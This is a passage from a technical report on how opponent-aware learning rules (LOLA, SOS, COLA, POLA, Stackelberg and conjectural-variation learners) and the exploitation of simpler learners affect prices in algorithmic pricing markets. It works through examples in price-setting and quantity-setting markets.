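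$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1-(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\left(\nabla^2_{\theta^2}V^2\right)^{-1}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

This is the LOLA update with −(∇²V²)⁻¹ in place of the rival's step size η. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) states that LOLA's rule becomes the Stackelberg rule if the predicted step is a Newton step, which uses curvature to aim straight for the optimum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes LOLA as the first-order truncation of the Stackelberg derivative.

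A Stackelberg leader needs to know the curvature of the rival's payoff, but not the rival's learning rate. It also needs the rival to learn fast enough to stay close to its best response. A leader facing a slow learner would base its choices on reactions that have not happened yet. In the algorithm of Fiez and colleagues, both players therefore update at every step, but the follower has the higher learning rate. The algorithm's guarantees are weaker in general-sum games, which include the pricing games that matter for collusion. In zero-sum games, with exact gradients, it converges only to points that satisfy the local conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium. In general-sum games, Fiez and colleagues proved only that it converges to such an equilibrium from a nearby starting point, and it may settle elsewhere.

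*Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a way to estimate the cross-derivative from sampled play, for designing a machine's body and its controller together. The designer of such a machine can inspect both learners, whereas a seller cannot inspect a competitor's learner.

### A gain for the leader and a loss for the pair

If the follower always has a single best response, a Stackelberg leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Fiez and colleagues cite this as a known result and add that the follower may do better or worse. They illustrate it with two sellers of the same good who choose how much to produce. The market price is 100 minus their total output, and producing a unit costs the first seller 5 and the second 2.

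This market is simple enough to work out both rules by hand. The naive gradient for seller 1 is 95 − 2q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs. An extra unit from seller 2 lowers the price by 1 and so costs seller 1 an amount q₁, and an extra unit from seller 1 lowers seller 2's gradient by 1. The shaping term is the product of the two effects and the assumed step size, or ηq₁. It is positive, so seller 1 produces more in order to make its rival cut back. The curvature of seller 2's profit is −2, so the Stackelberg rule corresponds to an η of ½. When seller 1 anticipates and seller 2 is a naive learner, the two come to rest at the following points:

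| Step size η that seller 1 assumes | Output 1 | Output 2 | Profit 1 | Profit 2 | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 30.7 | 33.7 | 940 | 1,133 | 2,074 |
| 0.1 (short look-ahead) | 32.9 | 32.6 | 972 | 1,061 | 2,033 |
| 0.5 (full response) | 46.0 | 26.0 | 1,058 | 676 | 1,734 |
| 1 (overestimated response) | 92.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A longer look-ahead increases seller 1's profit up to the Stackelberg point, but joint profit and price both fall throughout, with the price going from about 36 to 28 at the Stackelberg point. In the last row, a seller expects twice the response it will actually get, so it produces far too much and earns nothing.

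Anticipating a rival's update does not by itself imply joint gain. Both rules maximise only the agent's own return and use the derivatives of the rival's payoff to work out how to influence the rival, so the rival may gain or lose. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 can get agent 2 to cooperate only by making cooperation worthwhile for it, so both gain. Seller 1 gets its rival to cut production by making production less worthwhile, so the rival loses. Joint gain is impossible in a zero-sum game, but LOLA still changes how agents learn there. Foerster and colleagues tested it on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. LOLA pairs played the equilibrium strategy 98.8 percent of the time and naive pairs never did, while the average payoff was zero in both cases.

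### The tandem game and Stable Opponent Shaping

When both agents anticipate, both can lose. Letcher and colleagues demonstrated this with a game about two riders who face opposite directions on a tandem bicycle. They pedal with forces *x* and *y*, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each rider wants to minimise a loss:

$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

The squared term penalises both riders for working against each other, and the other term represents each rider's preference for pedalling forwards. Naive learners settle where *x* + *y* = 1, and their losses there add up to zero.

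At such a point neither rider can gain by changing its own force, so the naive gradient is zero. The rival's predicted step is also zero, which removes the second term of the full LOLA gradient but leaves the shaping term. Rider 1 would be better off if rider 2 pedalled less, and rider 2 will pedal less on its next step if rider 1 pedals harder, so rider 1 pedals harder. Rider 2 reasons the same way. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", because each rider expects the other to give way and neither does.

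With a learning rate of α, two LOLA riders can come to rest only where

$$x+y=\frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}.$$

This is more than 1 for any α below ¼, and above ¼ the forces grow without limit. In 300 runs with an α of 0.1, the total force was therefore 4/3, and the riders' average loss was 4/9 instead of zero. A smaller α reduces this loss but also slows learning.

The shaping term is also useful because it does not vanish at equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) argues that this property lets opponent-aware learners influence which of several equilibria they reach, since the term can change which starting points lead to each one. Agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma need a push of this kind to escape mutual defection, but in the tandem game it drives them away from points where they would have done better to stay.

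Letcher and colleagues' solution, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number *p* between 0 and 1. At 1 the agents use the full LOLA gradient, and at 0 they use LookAhead, which does stay at the equilibria of the tandem game. The algorithm recalculates *p* at every step using two rules:

- If the shaping term works against the LookAhead update, *p* shrinks until the combined update still makes progress in LookAhead's direction.
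- If the players' naive gradients are close to zero, *p* shrinks to the square of their length, so that shaping fades out near an equilibrium.

SOS provably converges to stable equilibria from nearby starting points if the learning rate is small enough. In the tandem game its average loss was zero, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it mostly reached tit-for-tat, with results almost identical to LOLA's.

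This shows that shaping can help agents find cooperation without preventing them from converging afterwards. But the algorithm calculates a single *p* from all the players' gradients, which is easy when one researcher runs every agent. Two competing sellers would have to share their gradients or each use their own version, which the proofs do not cover.

### Agents that are wrong about each other

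Two LOLA agents also mispredict each other, because each expects the other to take a naive step and neither does. Researchers suspected that this mistake caused the result in the tandem game. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *COLA* by building agents that do not make the mistake.

LOLA can be extended to higher orders, so that a second-order agent expects a LOLA rival, a third-order agent expects a second-order rival, and so on. If the updates converge as the order increases, the agents in the limit predict each other's updates correctly, but often the updates do not converge. In the tandem game, for example, with a learning rate of 1 and both riders starting from rest, the proposed step grows from 2 for a naive learner to 6 for LOLA, 14 for the second order and 30 for the third.

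Consistent LOLA, or COLA, skips the hierarchy and looks directly for a pair of update functions, *f*₁ and *f*₂, that correctly predict each other:

$$f_1=-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}L^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2),\qquad f_2=-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2)$$

Willi and colleagues represented each function with a neural network and trained the networks to minimize the difference between the two sides of these equations over a wide range of policies. This often worked at learning rates where the hierarchy diverges.

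Willi and colleagues proved that agents in the tandem game can predict each other perfectly and still move away from every one of its stable equilibria. The riders' mistaken beliefs about each other are therefore not the root cause of the failure, because each rider still benefits from making the other give way even when both know that the other has the same incentive.

COLA's results also depended heavily on α, which in these experiments was both the agents' own learning rate and the rate they assumed for their rival. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an α of 0.03, every method tested ended in mutual defection. An agent that expects its rival to react only slightly has little reason to try to influence it. With an α of 1, COLA agents learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible total payoff, while higher-order LOLA diverged.

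Anticipation had different effects in two other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing. At a high α, only COLA consistently reached the equal split, and at a low α every method reached the unequal one. Both splits add up to $10, so anticipation changed only how the money was divided. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and a crash is disastrous for both. At a high α, COLA agents swerved, whereas SOS agents and LOLA agents using the Taylor expansion crashed. LOLA agents that calculated V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) without the expansion also swerved, so the approximation caused LOLA's crashes.

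### The same policy in different parameters

LOLA's results also depend on how a programmer represents a policy. Suppose one agent stores a number θ and converts it into a probability of cooperating, while another stores θ/2 and doubles it before the conversion. They behave identically. But the second agent's gradient is twice as large, and doubling the stored number also doubles the effect of each step, so one update changes its behaviour about four times as much. This affects a LOLA agent twice, because it calculates one gradient step for itself and another for its rival.

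Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that the way a policy is represented can determine which equilibrium LOLA agents reach, as well as how fast. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives both agents *f*/2 points, where *f* is between 1 and 2. They ran each condition 20 times. With well-chosen settings, LOLA agents that stored one number for each situation found tit-for-tat in every run. Agents with neural network policies often failed to find it at lower values of *f*. LOLA agents never found it after a linear change of variables, which does not change the set of possible policies.

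Zhao and colleagues' alternative, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures the size of an update by how much it changes behaviour. The agent picks the policy that maximises its return after the rival's response, minus a penalty for departing from its current action probabilities. It assumes that the rival chooses its response in the same way. The problem is defined in terms of policies rather than parameters, so if it has a unique solution, agents that behave identically also update identically. Solving it exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the solution with many small gradient steps.

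The approximation worked with neural networks and was mostly unaffected by the change of variables. Zhao and colleagues also tested policies that used the whole history of play, running each method ten times. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a program that always defects. LOLA agents often ended up defecting against each other.

POLA matters for competing firms because it is better suited than LOLA to opponent modelling. A seller can use a rival's past prices to estimate how the rival behaves in each situation, but not to recover the weights of the rival's network, since many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. A LOLA seller would have to pick one set arbitrarily, and its update would depend on that choice, a problem POLA avoids. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, POLA agents that inferred their rival's policy from its moves behaved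 much like those that could read its parameters, and in the Coin Game they were only slightly less cooperative.

These agents still ran their rival's learning process in a simulator with known rules and payoffs, and needed many simulated games for every update. A seller would first have to build such a simulator, which would include estimating its competitor's profits. Zhao and colleagues note that two POLA agents still mispredict each other's updates. They add that COLA makes those predictions consistent but remains sensitive to how programmers represent the policies.

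## How anticipation moves prices in a two-seller market

In the previous section's quantity-setting market, a seller that anticipated its rival's updates drove the price down. When sellers set prices instead, as online shops and petrol stations do, the same update rule drives the price up. Both effects can be calculated exactly if demand is simple enough. The example below and its variations are this report's own calculations.

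### Sellers who set prices

Two sellers have no costs, and each posts a single price. Seller *i* sells

$$q_i = 1 - p_i + b\,p_j$$

units, where *b* is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the products compete. Its profit is its price multiplied by this quantity, so seller 1's naive gradient is 1 − 2p₁ + bp₂. Setting both sellers' gradients to zero gives the Nash price, 1/(2 − *b*). A single owner of both products would charge 1/(2 − 2*b*).

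LOLA adds its shaping term. If the rival raises its price by a small amount, seller 1's profit rises by bp₁ times that amount. If seller 1 raises its own price, the rival's gradient rises by *b* times the increase. Multiplying the two effects by the step size η that seller 1 assumes for its rival gives ηb²p₁, so seller 1 stops adjusting where

$$1 - 2p_1 + b\,p_2 + \eta b^2 p_1 = 0.$$

If both sellers use LOLA, they come to rest at

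$$p = \frac{1}{2 - b - \eta b^2}.$$

In this example, *b* and η are both 0.5. This η is a natural choice because, with it, a naive rival reaches its exact best response in one step.

| | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0% |
| Two LOLA learners | 0.727 | 0.463 | 33% |
| Joint-profit maximum | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

The LOLA sellers capture about a third of the available profit gain, although their price moves only 18 percent of the way to the joint-profit price. Varying *b* raises that share only slightly. With η at 0.5, it peaks at 36 percent when *b* is two-thirds.

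A larger η would raise the price further, and at 1/*b*, which is 2 here, the sellers would charge the joint-profit price. But a real naive learner with a step size above 1 would overshoot its best response by more each time and never settle. At an η of 1, the price is 0.8 and the profit gain is 64 percent. The sellers would reach the joint-profit price only if they badly overestimated how strongly a rival reacts.

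Sellers that predict the rival's next step without trying to influence it stay at the Nash price of 0.667, because the predicted step there is zero. The whole price increase therefore comes from the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues use a version of LOLA that restores the term Foerster and colleagues dropped. This version gives a price of 0.714, so the increase doesn't depend on dropping that term.

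### Sellers who set quantities

Now let the sellers choose outputs q₁ and q₂, with a market price of 1 − q₁ − q₂ and still no costs. The naive gradient is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂ and the shaping term is ηq₁, so two LOLA sellers each produce

$$q = \frac{1}{3-\eta}.$$

At an η of 0.5, each seller produces 0.4 instead of the Nash output of 0.333. The price falls from 0.33 to 0.20, and each seller's profit falls from 0.111 to 0.08. Two sellers maximising joint profit would have produced 0.25 each and charged 0.50. The profit gain is therefore about −220 percent. At an η of 1, the price falls to zero, the sellers' cost. Restoring the dropped term brings the price to zero at an η of only 0.5.

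### Why the direction reverses

The shaping term is positive in both markets, so an anticipating seller always chooses a higher price when sellers set prices, which helps its rival, and a higher output when they set quantities, which hurts its rival.

The difference comes from how the rival wants to react. If seller 1 raises its price, some of its customers move to seller 2, which can then profitably raise its own price, so prices here are strategic complements. If seller 1 raises its output, the market price drops and seller 2 wants to produce less, so outputs are strategic substitutes. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer coined both terms in their 1985 paper *Multimarket Oligopoly*, which studies firms that compete in two markets. It finds that the same distinction helps determine whether aggression in the first market brings a strategic cost or benefit in the second.

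A short calculation covers both cases. In a symmetric market, let *g* be the effect of a small increase in one seller's action on the other's profit, and let *c* be its effect on the other's gradient. The shaping term pushes each seller's action by ηgc. That push changes the rival's profit by *g* times as much, or

$$\eta g^2 c.$$

Neither η nor *g*² can be negative, so the sign depends only on *c*. When the goods are complements, *c* is positive and each seller's attempt to steer its rival benefits the rival, but when they are substitutes, *c* is negative and the attempt harms the rival. Neither seller's algorithm includes a preference between helping and harming the other.

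### When only one seller anticipates

Suppose seller 1 uses LOLA and seller 2 is a naive learner, with *b* and η again at 0.5. Seller 1 settles at a price of 0.714 and seller 2 at 0.679. Both charge more than the Nash price, but seller 2 earns more, 0.460 against 0.446, because it undercuts a rival that keeps its price high. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the LOLA agent earned more than the naive one.

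The table shows what a seller earns in each market with each kind of software.

| Market and own software | Naive rival | LOLA rival |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, naive | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| Prices, LOLA | 0.446 | 0.463 |
| Quantities, naive | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| Quantities, LOLA | 0.125 | 0.080 |

LOLA is the better choice for a seller in both markets, whatever the rival uses. In the price market, a seller that switches to LOLA raises its own profit by about half a percent and a naive rival's by 3.6 percent. If the software cost anything to install, each seller might therefore prefer that the other adopt it. In the quantity market, the incentive to switch is much stronger, but the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma because both earn less after both switch than they did as naive learners, while buyers benefit.

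Fiez and colleagues distinguish games in which both players benefit if one of them leads from games in which each player wants to lead. They leave the question of how to tell which kind a game is to future work. The price market is the first kind, and the quantity market is the second.

In a simulation in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023), the follower was an ordinary gradient learner, and the leader again ended up producing twice as much as the follower. That puts the market price at 13.25, compared with 17.33 at the Nash equilibrium.

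### Conjectural variations

The theory of conjectural variations, which dates back to Arthur Bowley in 1924, describes firms that guess how their rivals will react. A firm's conjecture, *r*, is how much it expects its rival's action to change for each unit change in its own. The firm then picks the action that would be best if the guess were right.

Rasmusen (1999), in *Conjectural Variation*, describes three standard values of *r*, the amount by which each of two quantity-setting firms expects the other to change its output for each extra unit it produces itself. If *r* is 0, each firm expects no reaction, and the result is the Nash equilibrium. If *r* is −1, each expects the other to offset any extra output exactly, so neither expects producing more to lower the price, and output rises to the competitive level. If *r* is 1, each expects the other to match any extra output, and identical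 firms produce as much as a cartel would.

LOLA fits straight into this scheme. A LOLA seller acts on a conjecture equal to η times the effect of its own action on the rival's gradient, which is ηb in the price market and −η in the quantity market. The two resting points become

$$p = \frac{1}{2-b-br} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q=\frac{1}{3+r}.$$

With *b* and η at 0.5, the price-setting sellers have a conjecture of 0.25 and the quantity-setting sellers one of −0.5.

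Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff made this connection in general in a 2019 machine-learning workshop paper, *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*. They derive a family of learning rules, including the naive, LOLA and Stackelberg updates, by varying what each agent conjectures about the others. In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (2023), Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues describe the case in which both players expect a best response as a double-sided Stackelberg game. Two LOLA sellers with an η of 0.5 fit this case exactly.

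The theory has a poor reputation among game theorists. Rasmusen objects that the beliefs come from outside the model, and that zero is the only conjecture under which nobody is mistaken. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne, 2025) repeats a related complaint that any outcome can be an equilibrium under some set of conjectures, which would mean the theory predicts nothing.

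This objection is weaker against software, because a programmer sets a LOLA agent's η and it can be looked up, unlike a manager's beliefs about a competitor. The chosen value may still be wrong, and two LOLA sellers do mispredict each other. Willi and colleagues set out to remove this inconsistency.

Requiring the conjecture to match the rival's actual reaction, a condition Timothy Bresnahan introduced in 1981, shows how much the error matters. Calderone and colleagues find such conjectures by repeatedly replacing each player's guess with the reaction of a rival who holds the current guess. In the price market, starting from naive sellers, the conjecture rises from 0 to 0.25, then 0.267, and settles at 0.268. The final price is 0.732, compared with 0.727 when the conjecture is 0.25. In the quantity market, the conjecture goes from 0 to −1/2, −2/3 and −3/4, and the price falls from 1/3 to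 1/5, 1/7 and 1/9 on its way to zero. Correcting the mistaken beliefs makes both effects larger, so the mistakes do not cause the price changes in either market.

The same method gives a rough estimate for the market of Calvano and colleagues. Near the Nash price of 1.47, a seller's best response rises by about 0.42 for each unit increase in its rival's price. If both sellers set prices expecting this response from each other, they would settle at about 1.67, with a profit gain of roughly 63 percent. That price is clearly above the 1.55 or so that domination-avoiding learners rarely exceed, but the profit gain is below the 85 percent that patiently trained Q-learners reach without anticipation.

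### The same prices without any anticipation

Sellers can end up acting on a conjecture they were never given. In *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, Light and Wang (2026) study sellers who learn demand by experiment. Each seller varies its price slightly around its current level for a while, fits a straight line to its own sales, and moves part of the way towards the price that looks best. It may not see all of its rivals' prices.

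Suppose two sellers cannot see each other's prices, but their price experiments happen to coincide. Each tends to try a higher price when the other does, so it loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone. Because its regression omits the rival's price, the seller underestimates how sensitive buyers are to its own. Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, such sellers converge to a conjectural-variations equilibrium, in which the correlation between their experiments serves as the conjecture. If the sellers see all prices, or experiment independently, they converge to the Nash equilibrium.

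In the price market above, *r* in their formula equals the correlation between the sellers' experiments when those experiments are of equal size. A correlation of 0.25 produces a price of 0.727, the same as with two LOLA sellers. Perfectly synchronised experiments produce the joint-profit price of 1.

Correlation of this kind is plausible. Light and Wang point to repricing tools that update many clients on the same schedule, and to evidence that tools on Amazon reset prices at night. But correlation doesn't always raise prices. In a market where small sellers can see a large seller's price but not each other's, positively correlated experiments can produce negative conjectures and prices below the Nash level. A comparison between anticipating and non-anticipating learners therefore needs both kinds to experiment in the same way, or an effect of correlated experiments could be mistaken for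 an effect of anticipation.

A third party could also choose the conjectures. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025), a coordinator picks a target outcome and gives each player a conjecture that makes its part of the target look optimal. The players then optimise independently, without exchanging information. The method is meant to reach outcomes that are good for the group. But if a software supplier built a conjecture of 1 into both sellers' pricing tools, the sellers would charge the joint-profit price, and each tool would appear to be maximising its own client's profit.

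### When firms choose how fast their software learns

A firm can also do the anticipating itself and use a pricing algorithm that doesn't anticipate. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, October 2026) analyses two firms that each choose a learning rate for their pricing algorithm and then let it run. Each algorithm adjusts the probability of charging the higher of two prices. The firms care about total discounted profit over the whole learning process.

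Their numerical example uses these profits:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge high** | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| **Charge low** | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

The low price is always the better reply, so both algorithms move steadily towards it. If *x* and *y* are the two probabilities of charging the high price, firm 1's algorithm lowers *x* at the speed

$$\frac{\gamma_1}{2}(2-y),$$

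where γ₁ is its learning rate. Since the low price is dominant, one might expect each firm to want the fastest possible algorithm. But the formula also shows that an algorithm moves faster when its rival is already likely to charge the low price. Undercutting an expensive rival gains 1, while matching a cheap one saves 2. A firm whose algorithm cuts prices quickly therefore speeds up its rival's price cuts, and loses the profit it was making from a rival that still charged a lot.

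Askenazi-Golan and colleagues start both probabilities at 0.9 with a discount rate of 1. If firm 2's learning rate is 1, firm 1 does best with a rate of about 0.908. When both firms choose their rates, the equilibrium rate is lower, at about 0.479 each. Solving the equations at that rate shows that the market takes about 2.5 units of time to become fully competitive, compared with 1.2 if both rates were 1. Each firm's average discounted profit is about 4.3 instead of 2.5.

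The result, like the worked example, depends on whether prices are complements. They are not if a firm gains at least as much by undercutting an expensive rival as it saves by matching a cheap one. A faster algorithm then never speeds up its rival and usually slows it down, so each firm always wants to learn faster and no equilibrium with finite learning rates exists. Competing firms' prices may or may not be complements, though they usually are in textbook examples.

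With complements, a slow-learning equilibrium exists for some starting points if a firm that charges the low price loses enough when its rival switches from high to low. Patient firms choose slower algorithms, because the equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the discount rate. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues then ask what happens as complementarity gets weaker, and find two regimes:

- When the loss from a rival's switch is large relative to the gain from matching a low price, firms learn slowly mainly to avoid speeding up the rival. Weaker complementarity makes that less of a danger, so they choose faster algorithms.
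- When the relative loss is smaller, firms learn slowly mainly to prolong the period of high prices. Weaker complementarity means that one firm's high price does less to slow the other's descent, and the firms compensate by choosing even slower algorithms.

Complementary prices alone are not enough for the theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues to guarantee slow learning. In the two-price version of the market of Calvano and colleagues, a seller gains 0.031 by undercutting a high-priced rival and 0.105 by matching a low-priced one, so the prices are complements. The loss from a rival's switch to the low price is about 1.4 times the gain from matching. The equation used in the proof has a solution only if this ratio is about 1.9 or more, so the theorem does not guarantee slow learning in this market.

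These agents use ordinary payoff gradients, a difference from LOLA that Askenazi-Golan and colleagues stress. A firm influences its rival through its one-off choice of a learning rate. The high prices last only while the algorithms are learning, since prices reach the competitive level in finite time for every pair of positive learning rates. The model requires high starting prices, and it explains a slow decline in prices rather than a rise.

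LOLA's shaping term, which adds anticipation to the update rule, would make the same agents' high price permanent rather than temporary. From the same starting point of 0.9, two LOLA agents that assume a step size above about 0.1 would raise both probabilities to 1 and keep them there, although either could earn 9 instead of 8 by undercutting. Each keeps its price high because it expects that cutting it would lead the rival to cut sooner.

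Other work on how firms configure their algorithms reaches mixed conclusions. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, lets two players choose how much their Q-learning algorithms explore, and shows that both earn more than the one-shot Nash payoff in every equilibrium. In the experiments of Carissimo and colleagues, by contrast, selfish tuning brought Q-learners' prices down almost to the competitive level. The models differ in several ways, but an important reason is probably that Conjeaud's players care only about long-run average profit, whereas those of Carissimo and colleagues also count the profit they lose while learning. Even Conjeaud's players tend to explore more than would be best for them jointly.

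### Agents that cannot punish

In the worked example, a seller's policy is a single number, the price it posts regardless of what its rival charged the day before. It therefore can't learn to answer a price cut with one of its own. A LOLA seller influences its rival only through the rival's next update, and that influence is weak in this market. At an η of 0.5, a price increase of 1 raises the rival's next price by 0.25.

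Without memory of past prices, the sellers cannot make threats, so the one-third profit gain comes only from steering a rival's updates. Sellers whose software reads past prices could earn considerably more, because memory would give the shaping term much more scope to influence a rival, as it did for the LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

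## How one sophisticated agent can raise prices against a simpler one

In the previous section's price-setting example, a LOLA seller facing a naive rival raised its own price by about 7 percent and its rival's by about 2 percent. It had little influence because it could post only a single price. A seller that chooses at random among several prices, or reacts to its rival's price within minutes, can have much more. The research on such sellers doesn't use LOLA, and in some of it the rival doesn't learn at all, which makes it possible to separate the effect of anticipating a rival's learning from the effect of committing to a policy.

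### Random prices against a no-regret learner

Nisan and Zerah's theorem guarantees competitive prices only if every seller uses a domination-avoiding learner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where only one of two sellers uses a well-behaved learner.

In the main model, two sellers with no costs offer the same product to a buyer who will pay up to 1. Each chooses from *k* evenly spaced prices, the highest of which is 1, where *k* is at least 20. The cheaper seller makes the sale, and sellers with equal prices split it. If they play only once, the equilibrium price is at most 2/*k*, which is close to zero when *k* is large. The monopoly price is 1. One seller, the learner, installs a learning algorithm and leaves it running. The other, the optimiser, then looks for a pricing policy that does well against that algorithm.

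The learner can use any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose external regret per period shrinks to zero over time whatever the rival does. Some results require no swap regret, a stricter condition that implies no external regret. Swap regret extends internal regret to rules that replace several prices at once, such as charging 0.5 every time the learner charged 0.6 and 0.7 every time it charged 0.9.

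If both sellers use a common type of no-regret algorithm, such as multiplicative weights, prices converge to the competitive level in this market too. But the optimiser can instead ignore its rival and draw its price from the same distribution in every period. The learner then faces a fixed problem and can avoid regret only by charging a best response to that distribution in almost every period. The optimiser's choice of distribution therefore determines what the learner learns to charge.

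Even a crude strategy that requires no knowledge of the learner can raise prices. If the optimiser picks every price with equal probability, a learner that charges *p* makes the sale with a probability of about 1 − *p*. The learner earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, so it does best by charging ½. The optimiser then makes the sale whenever its own price is below ½. The learner earns about 0.25 a period and the optimiser about 0.125, so the buyer pays 0.375 on average in a market where the competitive price is close to zero.

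It can do better by making the learner indifferent between high and low prices. Suppose the optimiser's price exceeds *p* with probability *v*/*p*, for every *p* from *v* up to 1, and equals 1 with the remaining probability *v*. A learner that charges *p* then earns *p* × *v*/*p*, or *v*, whichever of these prices it picks. If it cuts its price, it sells more often but gains nothing. The optimiser can therefore get it to charge just under 1 by making very high prices slightly more likely. The optimiser undercuts this price in all but a fraction *v* of periods, and its own average profit is

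$$\int_v^1 p\cdot\frac{v}{p^2}\,dp = v\ln\frac{1}{v}.$$

This is highest when *v* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37 a period, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found matching values numerically on grids of up to 200 prices.

Although the optimiser enters second, it is the Stackelberg leader, because it fixes a policy and the learner comes to respond to it. The optimiser also has high regret, because the learner nearly always charges just under 1. With hindsight, the optimiser could have earned almost 1 a period by undercutting that price slightly every time, instead of 0.37. It forgoes this profit because the learner would soon have lowered its price too. In this market, the seller with high regret is the one that anticipates its rival's response, which matters for proposals to audit pricing software by its regret.

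### What the theorem guarantees

The general theorem applies to two sellers who share a fixed total demand. One is a learner with no external regret, and the other is an optimiser that earns at least as much as it would by pricing uniformly at random. Under these conditions, both sellers' average profits and the average price stay above a positive constant, however fine the price grid is. The optimiser does not have to find the best price distribution, or even use a fixed one.

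The proof first shows that random pricing earns the optimiser a fixed amount per period, because the learner's best response to it is never a very low price. It then shows that the learner must share in the gains. If the optimiser earns *c* a period, it must have charged at least *c*/2 in at least a fraction *c*/2 of periods. The learner could then have earned at least *c*²/8 a period by always charging *c*/2. Because the learner has no regret, it did earn at least this much, apart from an amount that vanishes over time.

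The proof guarantees the optimiser only 6/625 a period, or about 0.01, which is below the highest possible competitive price of 0.02 on a grid of 100 prices. Replacing the proof's rough bound on the learner's response to random pricing with the exact response calculated above raises the optimiser's minimum to about 0.125. Even with a passable optimiser, the average price is therefore at least an eighth of the monopoly level, but the figure of 0.74 requires a good one.

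The result also holds when the more expensive seller keeps some customers, as in the logit model that Calvano and colleagues used. But total demand is fixed in both versions, so high prices never stop buyers from buying. The optimiser's strategy depends on sometimes charging very high prices, which would cost it more if buyers could choose not to buy.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues offer a counterexample to Calvano and colleagues' argument that high prices not backed by punishment reflect a failure to optimise. If the learner has no swap regret and the optimiser uses its best fixed distribution of prices, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount per period by switching to any other algorithm. The optimiser's prices do not depend on the learner's, so the optimiser cannot use them to threaten punishment.

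However, if the optimiser cut its prices for good, the learner would eventually cut its own, so the optimiser has no reason to make such a cut. Nobody programmed this response as a punishment, but it deters price cuts in much the same way. The claim that there are no threats is therefore more convincing about the code than about the sellers' incentives.

### Mapping a frozen Q-learner

Firms may prefer to train pricing software in advance and then stop the learning, which makes the software predictable in a different way. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (2023), Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye trained two similar Q-learners against each other, discarded one and froze the other's pricing rule. They then put the frozen agent in a market with a new competitor, the attacker. The frozen agent always responds to the same pair of prices in the same way, so the attacker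 can discover its rule by experiment.

The method has three steps:

- **Exploration.** The attacker treats each of the 625 possible pairs of prices as a point in a network. Visiting a point reveals what the Q-learner charges next, and therefore which points the attacker can reach from there. It keeps heading for the nearest unexplored point until it has explored every point it can reach.
- **Planning.** The attacker searches the network for the repeating sequence of prices with the highest average profit.
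- **Exploitation.** It steers the market to that sequence by the shortest route and then repeats it indefinitely.

The attacker can maximise its own profit, or it can aim for high profits that both sellers share equally, which Rocher and colleagues call adversarial collusion. To collude this way, it estimates the Q-learner's profit by assuming that both sellers have the same costs and face the same demand.

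They tested the attack on Q-learners designed by Tesauro and Kephart, by Klein, and by Calvano and colleagues, each in its own market. In the first two markets, the seller with the lowest price gets every customer, and in Klein's the number of customers also falls as the price rises. The third market uses logit demand. The table shows average profits per period. Where the two sellers' profits differ, the Q-learner's is listed first.

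| Q-learner | Two Q-learners | Attacker exploits | Attacker colludes | Longest exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.002, 0.003 | 0, 0.600 | 0.300 each | 1,753 steps |
| Klein | 0.091 each | 0, 0.243 | 0.091 each | 1,464 steps |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255 each | 1,562 steps |

The sophisticated agent explores for 1,562 steps, which takes about nine weeks at one price change an hour. At the same rate, the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues would need about 97 years to settle. The agent often found the best sequence for adversarial collusion long before step 1,562, within 420 steps against the design by Tesauro and Kephart.

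Adversarial collusion is less of a threat than it sounds. It raised joint profits only in the market designed by Tesauro and Kephart, where two Q-learners earned almost nothing without an attacker. In the other two markets, two Q-learners together earned as much as a Q-learner and an attacker did.

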